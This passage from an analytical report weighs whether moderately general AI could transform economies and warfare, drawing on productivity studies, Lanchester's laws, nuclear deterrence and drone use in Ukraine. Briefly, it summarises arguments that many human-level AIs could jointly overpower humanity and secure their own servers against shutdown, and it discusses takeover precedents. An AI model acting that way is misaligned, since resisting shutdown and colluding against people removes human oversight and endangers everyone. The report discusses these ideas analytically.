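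So national statistics could easily miss the gains so far. Company records don't show much either. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, looked at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms and found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat (Linford, 2026, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*). Flat margins alone would prove little, because companies that all adopt the same tool may have to pass the savings on to customers. But a broad rise in productivity should have shown up in revenue per worker.

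In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year. Presumably few of them had in mind an AI that could do whole jobs.

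The small effects fit with how little people used AI. In 2025 Americans used it during about 6 percent of their working hours. If it had made them 1.8 times as productive in those hours, as in METR's newest trial, total output would have risen by about 5 percent, and most tools that year helped far less.

### Early-career jobs and call centres

Employment might change before productivity does, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records for millions of American workers. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what beginners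 learned from books more easily than what experienced workers learned on the job.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

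Both results could be right. Beginners are a small share of workers, so a fall in their hiring would hardly change the overall average, and Danish firms may have responded differently from American ones. The Danish surveys were also done in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

The two teams mainly disagree about whether AI caused the American decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers within the same firm, which rules out shocks that affected all of a firm's staff equally, but not shocks that made firms cut junior programmers in particular. The decline among young workers is therefore only suggestive evidence of an AI effect. Even if AI caused all of it, the decline would be far too small to change national growth much.

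Call centres are a better test in one respect, because chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who changed jobs found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Yet the industry association in the Philippines says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. The global decline has been far more gradual than the loss of telephone operators' jobs when American cities switched to dial telephones.

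### Why high test scores have changed so little

One could argue from these findings that large effects would require a system much more intelligent than moderate AGI, because AI already scores above 120 on IQ tests and the economy has hardly changed.

The call centres show the problem with this. Most people who answer customers' calls presumably have an IQ below 120, so a system doesn't need superhuman intelligence to do their job. If AI that scores 136 on an IQ test has not replaced them, either it lacks something other than a higher score, or something other than AI is preventing the change. There are at least three possible explanations.

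Present systems lack the breadth and reliability to do the full range of cognitive work, so they don't yet test whether moderate AGI would be enough. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, and notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported a board-game test in which models struggled to learn from experience, which any new employee must do, though later models may do better. Difficulty coordinating many agents could be another weakness.

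Unreliable work is worth surprisingly little. Suppose a person checks every result and redoes each failed task from scratch. As a share of the time the person would need without AI, the time per task is:

Human time = checking time + (1 − success rate)

| AI's success rate | Checking time | Human time | Output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 percent | 25 percent | 109 percent | 0.9 times |
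| 50 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent | 1.3 times |
| 80 percent | 25 percent | 45 percent | 2.2 times |
| 95 percent | 25 percent | 30 percent | 3.3 times |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 10 times |

At a success rate of 16 percent, similar to Fable 5's on freelance projects, AI wastes more time than it saves. The largest gain comes at the bottom of the table, where results are good enough that the person can check them less. A failed result usually has some value, so the real losses at the top of the table would be smaller, but the pattern would be similar. A somewhat more reliable system could therefore have large effects even if the effects today are small.

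If this explanation is right, AI should matter most where a computer can check the answer, and it should take over a task soon after reaching the human standard. Software and Epoch's charts fit both predictions. How sudden the wider change would be depends on how AI improves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "crashing wave", in which AI abruptly becomes good at a small set of tasks, from a "rising tide", in which it improves more steadily at many tasks. In a rising tide, many jobs could become worth automating within a few years of each other.

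Slow adoption is another possible explanation. If it is right, firms leave a lot of work to people that AI could already do well, and effects would keep growing for years even if models stopped improving. The survey of executives supports this, since most firms use AI but few have noticed any effect. So does the contrast between ordinary firms and Anthropic, where expert users may have got a large speed-up from similar models. But slow adoption can't explain the failures at Epoch or on the Remote Labor Index, where the users were willing, the models had the tools they needed, and most of the work was still not good enough.

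The third possible explanation is that intelligence was never the scarce input. The United States already has tens of millions of people as bright as a moderate AGI, and output may instead be limited by capital, customers, permits or time for experiments. In that case, even reliable and widely used AI would change little. Google DeepMind's October report is the best evidence for this view, because AI wrote most of the code there but progress did not speed up. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against it, as is customers' willingness to spend several times more on AI each year. Flat revenue per worker doesn't help distinguish between the three explanations, since they all predict it.

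This last explanation would also weaken forecasts based on superintelligence, because superintelligence would face most of the same limits. The argument from high test scores depends on the more specific claim that work is held up by problems too hard for bright people. Most of the recorded failures are more basic, such as a cluttered chart or a badly designed ring.

On present evidence, AI's lack of breadth and reliability explains most of the gap, and slow adoption explains why even the tasks it does well have little effect on national figures. The argument that it is a mistake to think of intelligence as scarce is harder to judge until AI can do whole jobs. New companies would then be the best test, because they have no old routines to change. If a firm built around reliable AI workers needed as many people as its older competitors to produce the same output, slow adoption could not be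 the reason.

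## Arguments and models about war: numbers, quality, speed and industry

An army only has to be better than its enemy. If AI makes one company 20 percent more productive, national growth hardly changes, but a 20 percent advantage over an equal opponent might win a war that would otherwise end in stalemate. A moderate AGI could therefore have a large military effect before it had a large economic one, if the other side had nothing similar.

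Moderate AGI could increase military power in four main ways. It could replace trained people who are in short supply, speed up staff work and planning, help to develop weapons, or enlarge its owner's economy until it could outproduce any rival's.

### Replacing trained people

Armed forces need years to train a pilot or an intelligence analyst, and in a long war they can lose them faster than they train replacements. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked American senators to imagine an AI equivalent to a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre thinks it could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks. In the extreme case, one side could strike so thoroughly that the other could not retaliate in kind. Programmers that good already exist, so the AI would not have to be superintelligent.

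Defenders could also use AI programmers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, includes cyber attack and defence among its four competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report finds that AI could shift the cyber balance towards defenders because it could write software with far fewer vulnerabilities. However, the AI systems that guard a network would become targets themselves.

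Outside computer networks, most military jobs need a body or a vehicle. A moderate AGI could interpret satellite pictures and schedule repairs, but it could not repair an engine. Flying a drone takes much less than general intelligence, so this route requires the least ability of the four. It is limited by the number of vehicles, the radio links to them, and how far commanders will let machines act without a person checking.

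### Staff work and planning

A military staff works out which units should move where, when, and with what supplies. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) concludes that small staffs working with AI agents can produce more workable options, faster, than large traditional ones. But they would need officers who can check the AI's recommendations and take over when networks fail, as well as more computing power than the American military now has for this purpose.

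Faster planning can save only the time that planning takes. Suppose a division needs 12 hours to plan an attack and then 24 hours to move its troops and ammunition. Instant planning would cut the total from 36 hours to 24, and a more intelligent planner could not cut it further without finding a quicker way to move.

Better plans might matter more than faster ones. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes operations that contain traps, moves that look attractive unless the planner thinks several decisions ahead. A side looking six decisions ahead could set traps that a side looking four ahead would miss, so a small difference in depth could suddenly produce a large difference in results. If that is right, more copies of the shallower planner would not help, because they would all miss the same traps. This is one of the better arguments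 that superintelligence would defeat moderate AGI in war.

The argument works best for a game like chess, in which both players see the whole board. In war neither side sees everything, and even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it did not have. Burdette and his co-authors expect AI to help those who hide as well as those who search. They imagine "fog of war machines" that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and real troop movements to confuse the enemy. They also point out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method guarantees an exact answer quickly in every case. But programs often solve such problems well enough in practice, so missing information is a firmer limit. Because units at the front know things that headquarters does not, they also expect senior commanders to keep setting goals and letting local units decide how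 to reach them.

### Weapons research

High ability should matter most in research, since exceptional discoveries depend more on the most able people than ordinary work does. But much weapons development is routine. A moderate AGI could probably make a drone cheaper or a battery lighter, even if it never discovered a new physical principle.

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate what faster research could do. If AI made undersea sensing technology improve ten times as fast as it does now, starting in 2030, then by 2040 the technology would have made a century's worth of progress at today's pace, far beyond what the designers of today's submarines planned for. Pruet and colleagues do not predict this, and say that nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science.

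AI could not make a research programme ten times faster if even a fifth of the programme's time went on experiments and trials that AI could not shorten. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, names laboratories, test ranges, factories and battlefield data as the likely bottlenecks. His example is the American P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that at first performed poorly at high altitude. After pilots reported the problem, engineers fitted a different engine, and the aircraft became one of the best of the war. An AI would need such reports to work on the right problems.

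### Outproducing rivals

A country with a larger economy can buy more of everything. But if two economies start out equal and one grows by 4 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the faster one takes about 36 years to become twice as large as the other. That is slow by military standards, so arguments for economic dominance usually assume much faster growth.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that calls itself speculative, asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without fighting anyone. It assumes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, so that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger:

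Growth rate = k × output

Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and at first grows by 5 percent a year, while the other has 40 percent and at first grows by 3.3 percent. The larger bloc's share reaches 67 percent after 10 years and 86 percent after 18, when its output is growing by 50 percent a year. Much of the divergence comes only after growth has become explosive.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* raises a more serious objection, that rivals can copy technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. Most factories are also outside the United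 States, so American companies would earn the most by using their AI abroad, where others could learn from it. The essay concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to stop the copying. A reply on LessWrong argues that even a small nation could do it if it was months or years ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument relies on superintelligence, because it assumes that AIs far ahead of everyone else's could keep secrets and stop hackers.

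*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) simulates two rival blocs, one of which has a head start of 3 to 24 months in AGI. In about half of 4,000 runs, the leader's income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 percent of those runs, a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing, as it would be if AI improved AI. In nearly all the rest, the leader pulls that far ahead by investing its extra income in computing hardware.

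The 96 percent partly reflects how Sytsma chose his inputs, since about five eighths of runs should include self-reinforcing technology. Even so, roughly 78 percent of the runs with it reach the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the runs without it. An AI agent in the model can be worth as little as one human worker, so dominance does not require superhuman workers. It usually depends on AI that speeds up its own improvement, and such AI would probably not stay at moderate ability for long.

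Sytsma also simulates a follower that takes medium-strength measures against the leader's hardware and research once the leader is five times as rich. These measures prevent the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 percent of the runs with it. The simulation leaves out alliances and war, and Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring military dominance.

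### Lanchester's laws

The value of a larger economy in war depends on how far numbers can make up for quality. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with two simple laws. In the square law, every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's quality times the enemy's number. Quality here means how many opposing units one unit destroys in an hour. A larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its number counts twice:

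Strength = quality × number²

Suppose 2,000 units at half effectiveness fight 1,000 units at full effectiveness. The larger force has a strength of 0.5 × 2,000² = 2 million, and the smaller has 1 × 1,000² = 1 million. If they fight until one side is gone, the larger force wins and keeps the difference of 1 million. Since 0.5 × 1,414² is about 1 million, it ends with about 1,414 units, having lost about 586 and destroyed 1,000.

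The linear law applies when units fight one against one, as with swords, or fire into an area without seeing their targets. Extra units then bring no double benefit:

Strength = quality × number

Under this law the same two forces are exactly equal and destroy each other. The table shows how large a weaker force must be to match a better one.

| Enemy's advantage in quality | Numbers needed, square law | Numbers needed, linear law |
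| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 times | 1.15 times | 1.33 times |
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The first row covers the effect of better gunners in the American tank trials, and the third is a case that RAND uses. According to ScienceBlog, the German Me 262 jet of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American Mustang, and the square law implies that three times as many Mustangs could have overcome it. In the RAND report's example of a future war, 950 cheap drones beat 300 autonomous jets that are nine times as good. About 304 drones would survive under the square law, whereas under the linear law the jets would win easily, with about 194 left.

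The 950 drones could also cost less than the 300 jets. The same report estimates that a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie costs 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. Drones are cheaper partly because they need no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training. If the jets cost as much as J-20s, the drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, a third less than the jets.

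If this is right, a moderate AGI with many drones could beat a superintelligence with few. But a million copies of a pilot program add nothing to the number in the formula without aircraft to fly. The square law may therefore favour the country with more factories over the one with better AI. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 article in China's military newspaper that cites the same law to argue for large drone swarms. Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) point out that American programmes to buy cheap drones are based on a similar bet, part of a debate about cheap and expensive weapons that is much older than AI.

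RAND's example also assumes that nobody can do much better than nine to one against a capable opponent. ScienceBlog reports that the Me 262's advantage is probably about the limit. History may support that limit for weapons designed by people, but it can hardly show what a superintelligence could design. No number of opponents could beat a weapon they could not hit. Lanchester's laws treat every difference between weapons as a difference of degree, and the simplest growth models do the same for differences between minds.

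Missiles complicate the picture further. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* sets beside Lanchester's laws the salvo equations of the American naval officer Wayne Hughes. In their simplest form:

Ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

If a fleet can intercept 40 missiles and two hits disable a ship, a salvo of 40 does nothing and a salvo of 60 disables ten ships. Extra missiles have no effect until the salvo exceeds what the fleet can intercept, after which they matter greatly, so a modest gain in output or defence could decide a battle or make no difference.

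### Methods, organisation and factories

Real battles follow these laws only loosely. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that the square law could reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima day by day, but he estimated the quality of each side from that same battle. The battle was also unusually simple, fought on a small island with no Japanese reinforcements. Later researchers, using daily figures for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, found no version of the laws that fitted both battles well.

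In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that weapons since about 1914 have been so deadly that troops in the open die whatever their number. Armies survive by using cover, spreading out, firing at the enemy so that other troops can move, and holding reserves well behind the front. How well they do this matters more than how many soldiers and weapons they have. Population, wealth and army size predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. In March 1918 German troops broke through badly arranged British defences with much the same technology that had produced years of stalemate. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed to break through defences arranged in depth.

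Biddle's argument counts against simple predictions based on numbers of drones, but not against moderate AGI in general. The methods he describes, such as using cover and coordinating fire, are hard to learn, and many armies never master them. A military with one program that did both well could install it in every vehicle on the same day. The soldiers around those vehicles would still have to learn to fight alongside them.

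An army may also use better tools badly, or in a strategy that doesn't work. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the AI-aided air campaign against Iran as another failure of strategic air power. Mitre told the senators that, historically, adopting a military technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks to adopting AI, using autonomous drones as the example. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that an AGI gives a state power only if it does particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which won't always be the case.

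Factories are slow to increase production even when everyone knows what to build. The United States needed more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to raise its output of 155 mm artillery shells from about 14,000 to about 40,000 a month, although the design was decades old. More intelligence might have helped it plan the new production lines, but it would still have had to wait for machine tools and explosives. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Lavelle recommends building flexible factories before AGI exists. He also recommends buying cheaper weapons that wear out sooner, so that production lines keep running and can switch to new designs.

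### Small forces that conquered large ones

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a country can win decisively without a very large advantage. He was answering people who thought that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal with small fleets. All three had better weapons and ships, and experience of earlier conquests, but none was more intelligent than the rulers he defeated. Kokotajlo stresses that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

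The usual reply is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, and an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso. That is true, but Afonso took ports he could supply and defend from the sea, not inland empires.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's count, they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. He thinks this supports his case, since a small group with an advantage can use other people's quarrels to recruit an army. But it also means that the force that beat the Aztecs was large, so in Lanchester's terms Cortés won with numbers as well as quality.

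The three conquerors were also exceptions. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. Kokotajlo said in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. His examples refute the idea that a conqueror must start stronger than everyone else combined, but they are poor evidence that a modest lead in AI would be enough today. The great powers already watch each other's technology closely, whereas the Aztecs had never seen a horse or a gun.

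In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could overpower humanity if they all worked together against it. The main objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that so many AIs would probably find a way to secure their own hardware.

### Nuclear retaliation

Unlike the Aztecs facing Spain, several countries today could destroy any attacker's cities. They have a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in other ways but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

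A strategic monopoly requires near perfection, so an advantage that would easily win a tank battle is not nearly enough. Suppose a country has 100 separate launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys them all only about 0.6 percent of the time, and on average five survive. If the chance per launcher is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent.

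In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI's effect on second-strike capability matters more for global security than its effects on economies or conventional forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that AI could weaken this capability by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or by finding mobile launchers on land. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that fast autonomous weapons might disable the command systems that order retaliation, and that AI advice could make leaders more likely to start a war. AI can give bad advice without being very intelligent, so the danger from advice could arise with AI at or below the moderate level.

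AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists six requirements for a successful disarming attack, one that leaves a rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It argues that none is physically impossible, but that meeting them all has cost too much. If cost is the only barrier, a country whose economy had grown many times larger through moderate AGI could eventually build enough sensors and missile defences to overcome it. This would take years, and rivals could see much of it happening. Unless the attacker was vastly richer, they could probably keep up by adding launchers and decoys, which would cost less than finding them.

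If the barrier is scientific, an attacker would need discoveries that people have sought for decades without success. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects superintelligence to make them by taking weapons research years or even centuries ahead of rivals. Finding submarines is the hardest part. Pruet and colleagues explain that better superconductors could make it practical to detect a submarine's metal hull with magnetic sensors over large areas, but AI has not yet produced a confirmed breakthrough in such materials. A moderate AGI might make one, since bright people make discoveries too, but its only special advantages over a rival's scientists would be numbers and speed.

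The defender could use AI as well. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. Old equipment makes this harder. The first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will have taken about 11 years to build, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If weapons science sped up a great deal, the navy might not be able to modify the submarines fast enough.

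Nuclear retaliation probably limits what a moderate AGI could achieve against another nuclear power. Overcoming that limit would take either superintelligence or a long period of explosive growth during which the other side failed to respond.

Fear of an AI breakthrough could cause a war before any breakthrough happened. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state which is behind has little motive to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but a much stronger one if it expects its rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. Forecasts that superintelligence will bring such an advantage are therefore dangerous if leaders believe them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that the threshold for this advantage may also be hard to see. Leaders would then be guessing how close a rival was. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting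 Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled forces, so that it could withstand a rival's lead.

Winter-Levy says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a secure nuclear arsenal does not prevent all coercion. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, because neither war threatened the loser's survival. Two nuclear powers could also fight over a third country or an island while keeping their arsenals in reserve. A moderate AGI that determined the outcome of such a war would have a large military effect, even if it could not find the other side's nuclear submarines.

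## Records of AI use in war and cyber operations

Several countries have used AI in combat, though all of it was less general than a moderate AGI. In Ukraine, image-recognition software steers small drones towards vehicles and soldiers. The American military has used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran, and hackers have used AI agents to break into computer networks. These cases come closest to testing the arguments about numbers, speed and planning.

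### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones now cause most of the casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) puts their share at about 80 percent. Latvian intelligence puts it at 70 to 80 percent for both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine built hardly any drones in 2022 and nearly 2 million in 2024. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, reports that Ukraine built 3 million in 2025 and planned more than 7 million for 2026.

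Ukraine officially counted more than one million drone strikes between January and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The monthly total rose from about 105,800 in January to 200,200 in June. About a fifth of the strikes killed or seriously wounded a soldier, and the rest hit vehicles, air defences, other drones and similar targets. Units earn points for each verified strike and spend them on new equipment. Verification makes it harder to invent strikes, but the points may lead units to prefer targets that are easy to hit and film.

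Very little of this required AI. A pilot flies a typical first-person-view (FPV) drone by radio, watching through its camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half a percent of that year's production.

Large numbers of cheap interceptor drones also explain much of Ukraine's success against Russia's long-range Shahed drones. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones on May 13 and 14, 2026, and the Ukrainian air force says it shot down or jammed 94 percent of them. One type of interceptor, the Sting, brought down more than 300. It costs about $2,300, while a Shahed costs at least $35,000. Most Ukrainian interceptors had no AI when the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* described them.

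### What automatic guidance adds

The most common AI on drones takes over only the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Basic versions work much like focus tracking in a good camera. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that software for such a specific, predictable task is easier to fit on a drone because it needs little computing power.

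CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers and concluded that automatic navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk gives similar figures, 20 and 80 percent, from one brigade's early results with his product. But a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit their targets 30–50 percent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The benefit of AI depends heavily on which hit rate for manually flown drones is right.

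The value of onboard AI also depends on its price. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, and Azhnyuk's company sells a vision module for about $70. But according to one person quoted by National Security Journal, the chips and cameras for onboard AI add so much to the price that three standard drones would be a better buy than one with AI. The table is based on the midpoints of the reported hit rates and the assumption that one drone with AI costs as much as three standard drones.

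| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, low estimate of hit rate | $350 | 15 percent | $2,330 |
| Standard, high estimate of hit rate | $350 | 40 percent | $880 |
| With a cheap AI module | $420 | 75 percent | $560 |
| With expensive AI | $1,050 | 75 percent | $1,400 |

Cheap AI is better value in both cases, by a factor of about four in one and about one and a half in the other. Expensive AI is worth buying only where standard drones usually miss, for example because of heavy jamming.

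Ukraine now seems convinced that cheap AI guidance works. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in 2026, but doesn't give the starting number. It also describes a test in which drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres and hit a moving vehicle without a pilot's help. Six passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. A drone that hit only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, so a single pass is weak evidence, but six of the seven would be unlikely to pass if they were all that poor.

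Guidance software also replaces pilot skill. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying takes much longer. *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success, so replacing that skill could matter a great deal.

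The software still recognises only broad categories, and people decide which targets to attack. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She also suspects that much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones comes from marketing.

### How the other side adapts

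A new weapon's hit rate may fall once the enemy adapts, so judging the weapon by its first year can overestimate its later value. According to figures from the British research institute RUSI in Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), 70 percent of Ukraine's American-made guided rockets hit their targets in 2022. After Russian forces adapted, the share fell to 30 percent in 2023 and 2024 and about 8 percent in 2025.

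Automatic guidance is one way to overcome jamming, but there are simpler ones. Russia and Ukraine both struggled to make AI guidance work in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The cable then became scarce, and the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500. This hurt Russia more because it relied more on these drones. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit better satellite navigation, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

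Camouflage also works against AI. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because soldiers hide them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* gives a higher figure, 70 percent, for software that searches drone video for enemy equipment and takes about 2.2 seconds per item. Both figures could be right, because the second doesn't count equipment the camera can't see as missed.

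### The effect on the front line

At the peak of its advance in 2025, Russia took 450 to 550 square kilometres a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* (2026), but in April 2026 it took 141. Ukraine's defence minister put Russia's dead and seriously wounded that month at 35,203, or about 250 for every square kilometre. By the end of November Russia had lost more ground than it gained for six weeks in a row, and in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) judged it very likely that the Russian autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength.

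Analysts interviewed by the Kyiv Independent credit Ukraine's improvement mainly to factors other than AI: better tactics, Russia's mistakes in expanding its drone force, and its loss of access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service.

Ukraine has not been able to break through either. In its autumn offensive near Sloviansk, it advanced 10 to 15 kilometres after months of wearing down Russian defences, according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026). RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains that attacking troops outrun their supplies and lose momentum, which gives the defenders time to recover.

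If Ukraine's drones have stopped Russia from winning a major campaign, they have had a large military effect as defined here, even though the front has hardly moved. This is plausible, because Russia has about three times Ukraine's manpower. But the effect would have come mostly from cheap drones with human pilots rather than from AI. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, also warns against generalising from this war. In Sandboxx's *Drones haven’t won the fight in Ukraine*, he calls the current style of fighting a symptom of the lack of control of the air.

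A more general AI could relieve the shortage of drone pilots. Over four months, Russia recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted as drone operators, according to a Ukrainian drone operator. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people still controlled the machines remotely. Azhnyuk thinks full autonomy could multiply the force of first-person-view (FPV) drones by 100.

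A moderate AGI could probably fly a drone as well as a trained pilot, but a small drone can't carry the computers needed to run the AGI. The AGI would have to run in a data centre and control the drone over a link that the enemy could jam, just as it jams a human pilot's. Lavelle warns in an article for the Modern War Institute that any part of a force without fast satellite links will not benefit directly from AGI. At the front, a simple program on a $70 module may therefore be more useful than an AGI that has lost contact with the drone. The AGI could still help by writing better programs for the module.

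### Choosing targets in Gaza and Iran

Armies have also used AI to sort intelligence and choose targets. Ukraine uses software from the American company Palantir to combine satellite, drone and other data. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) says this shortens delays that had left commanders waiting hours or even days.

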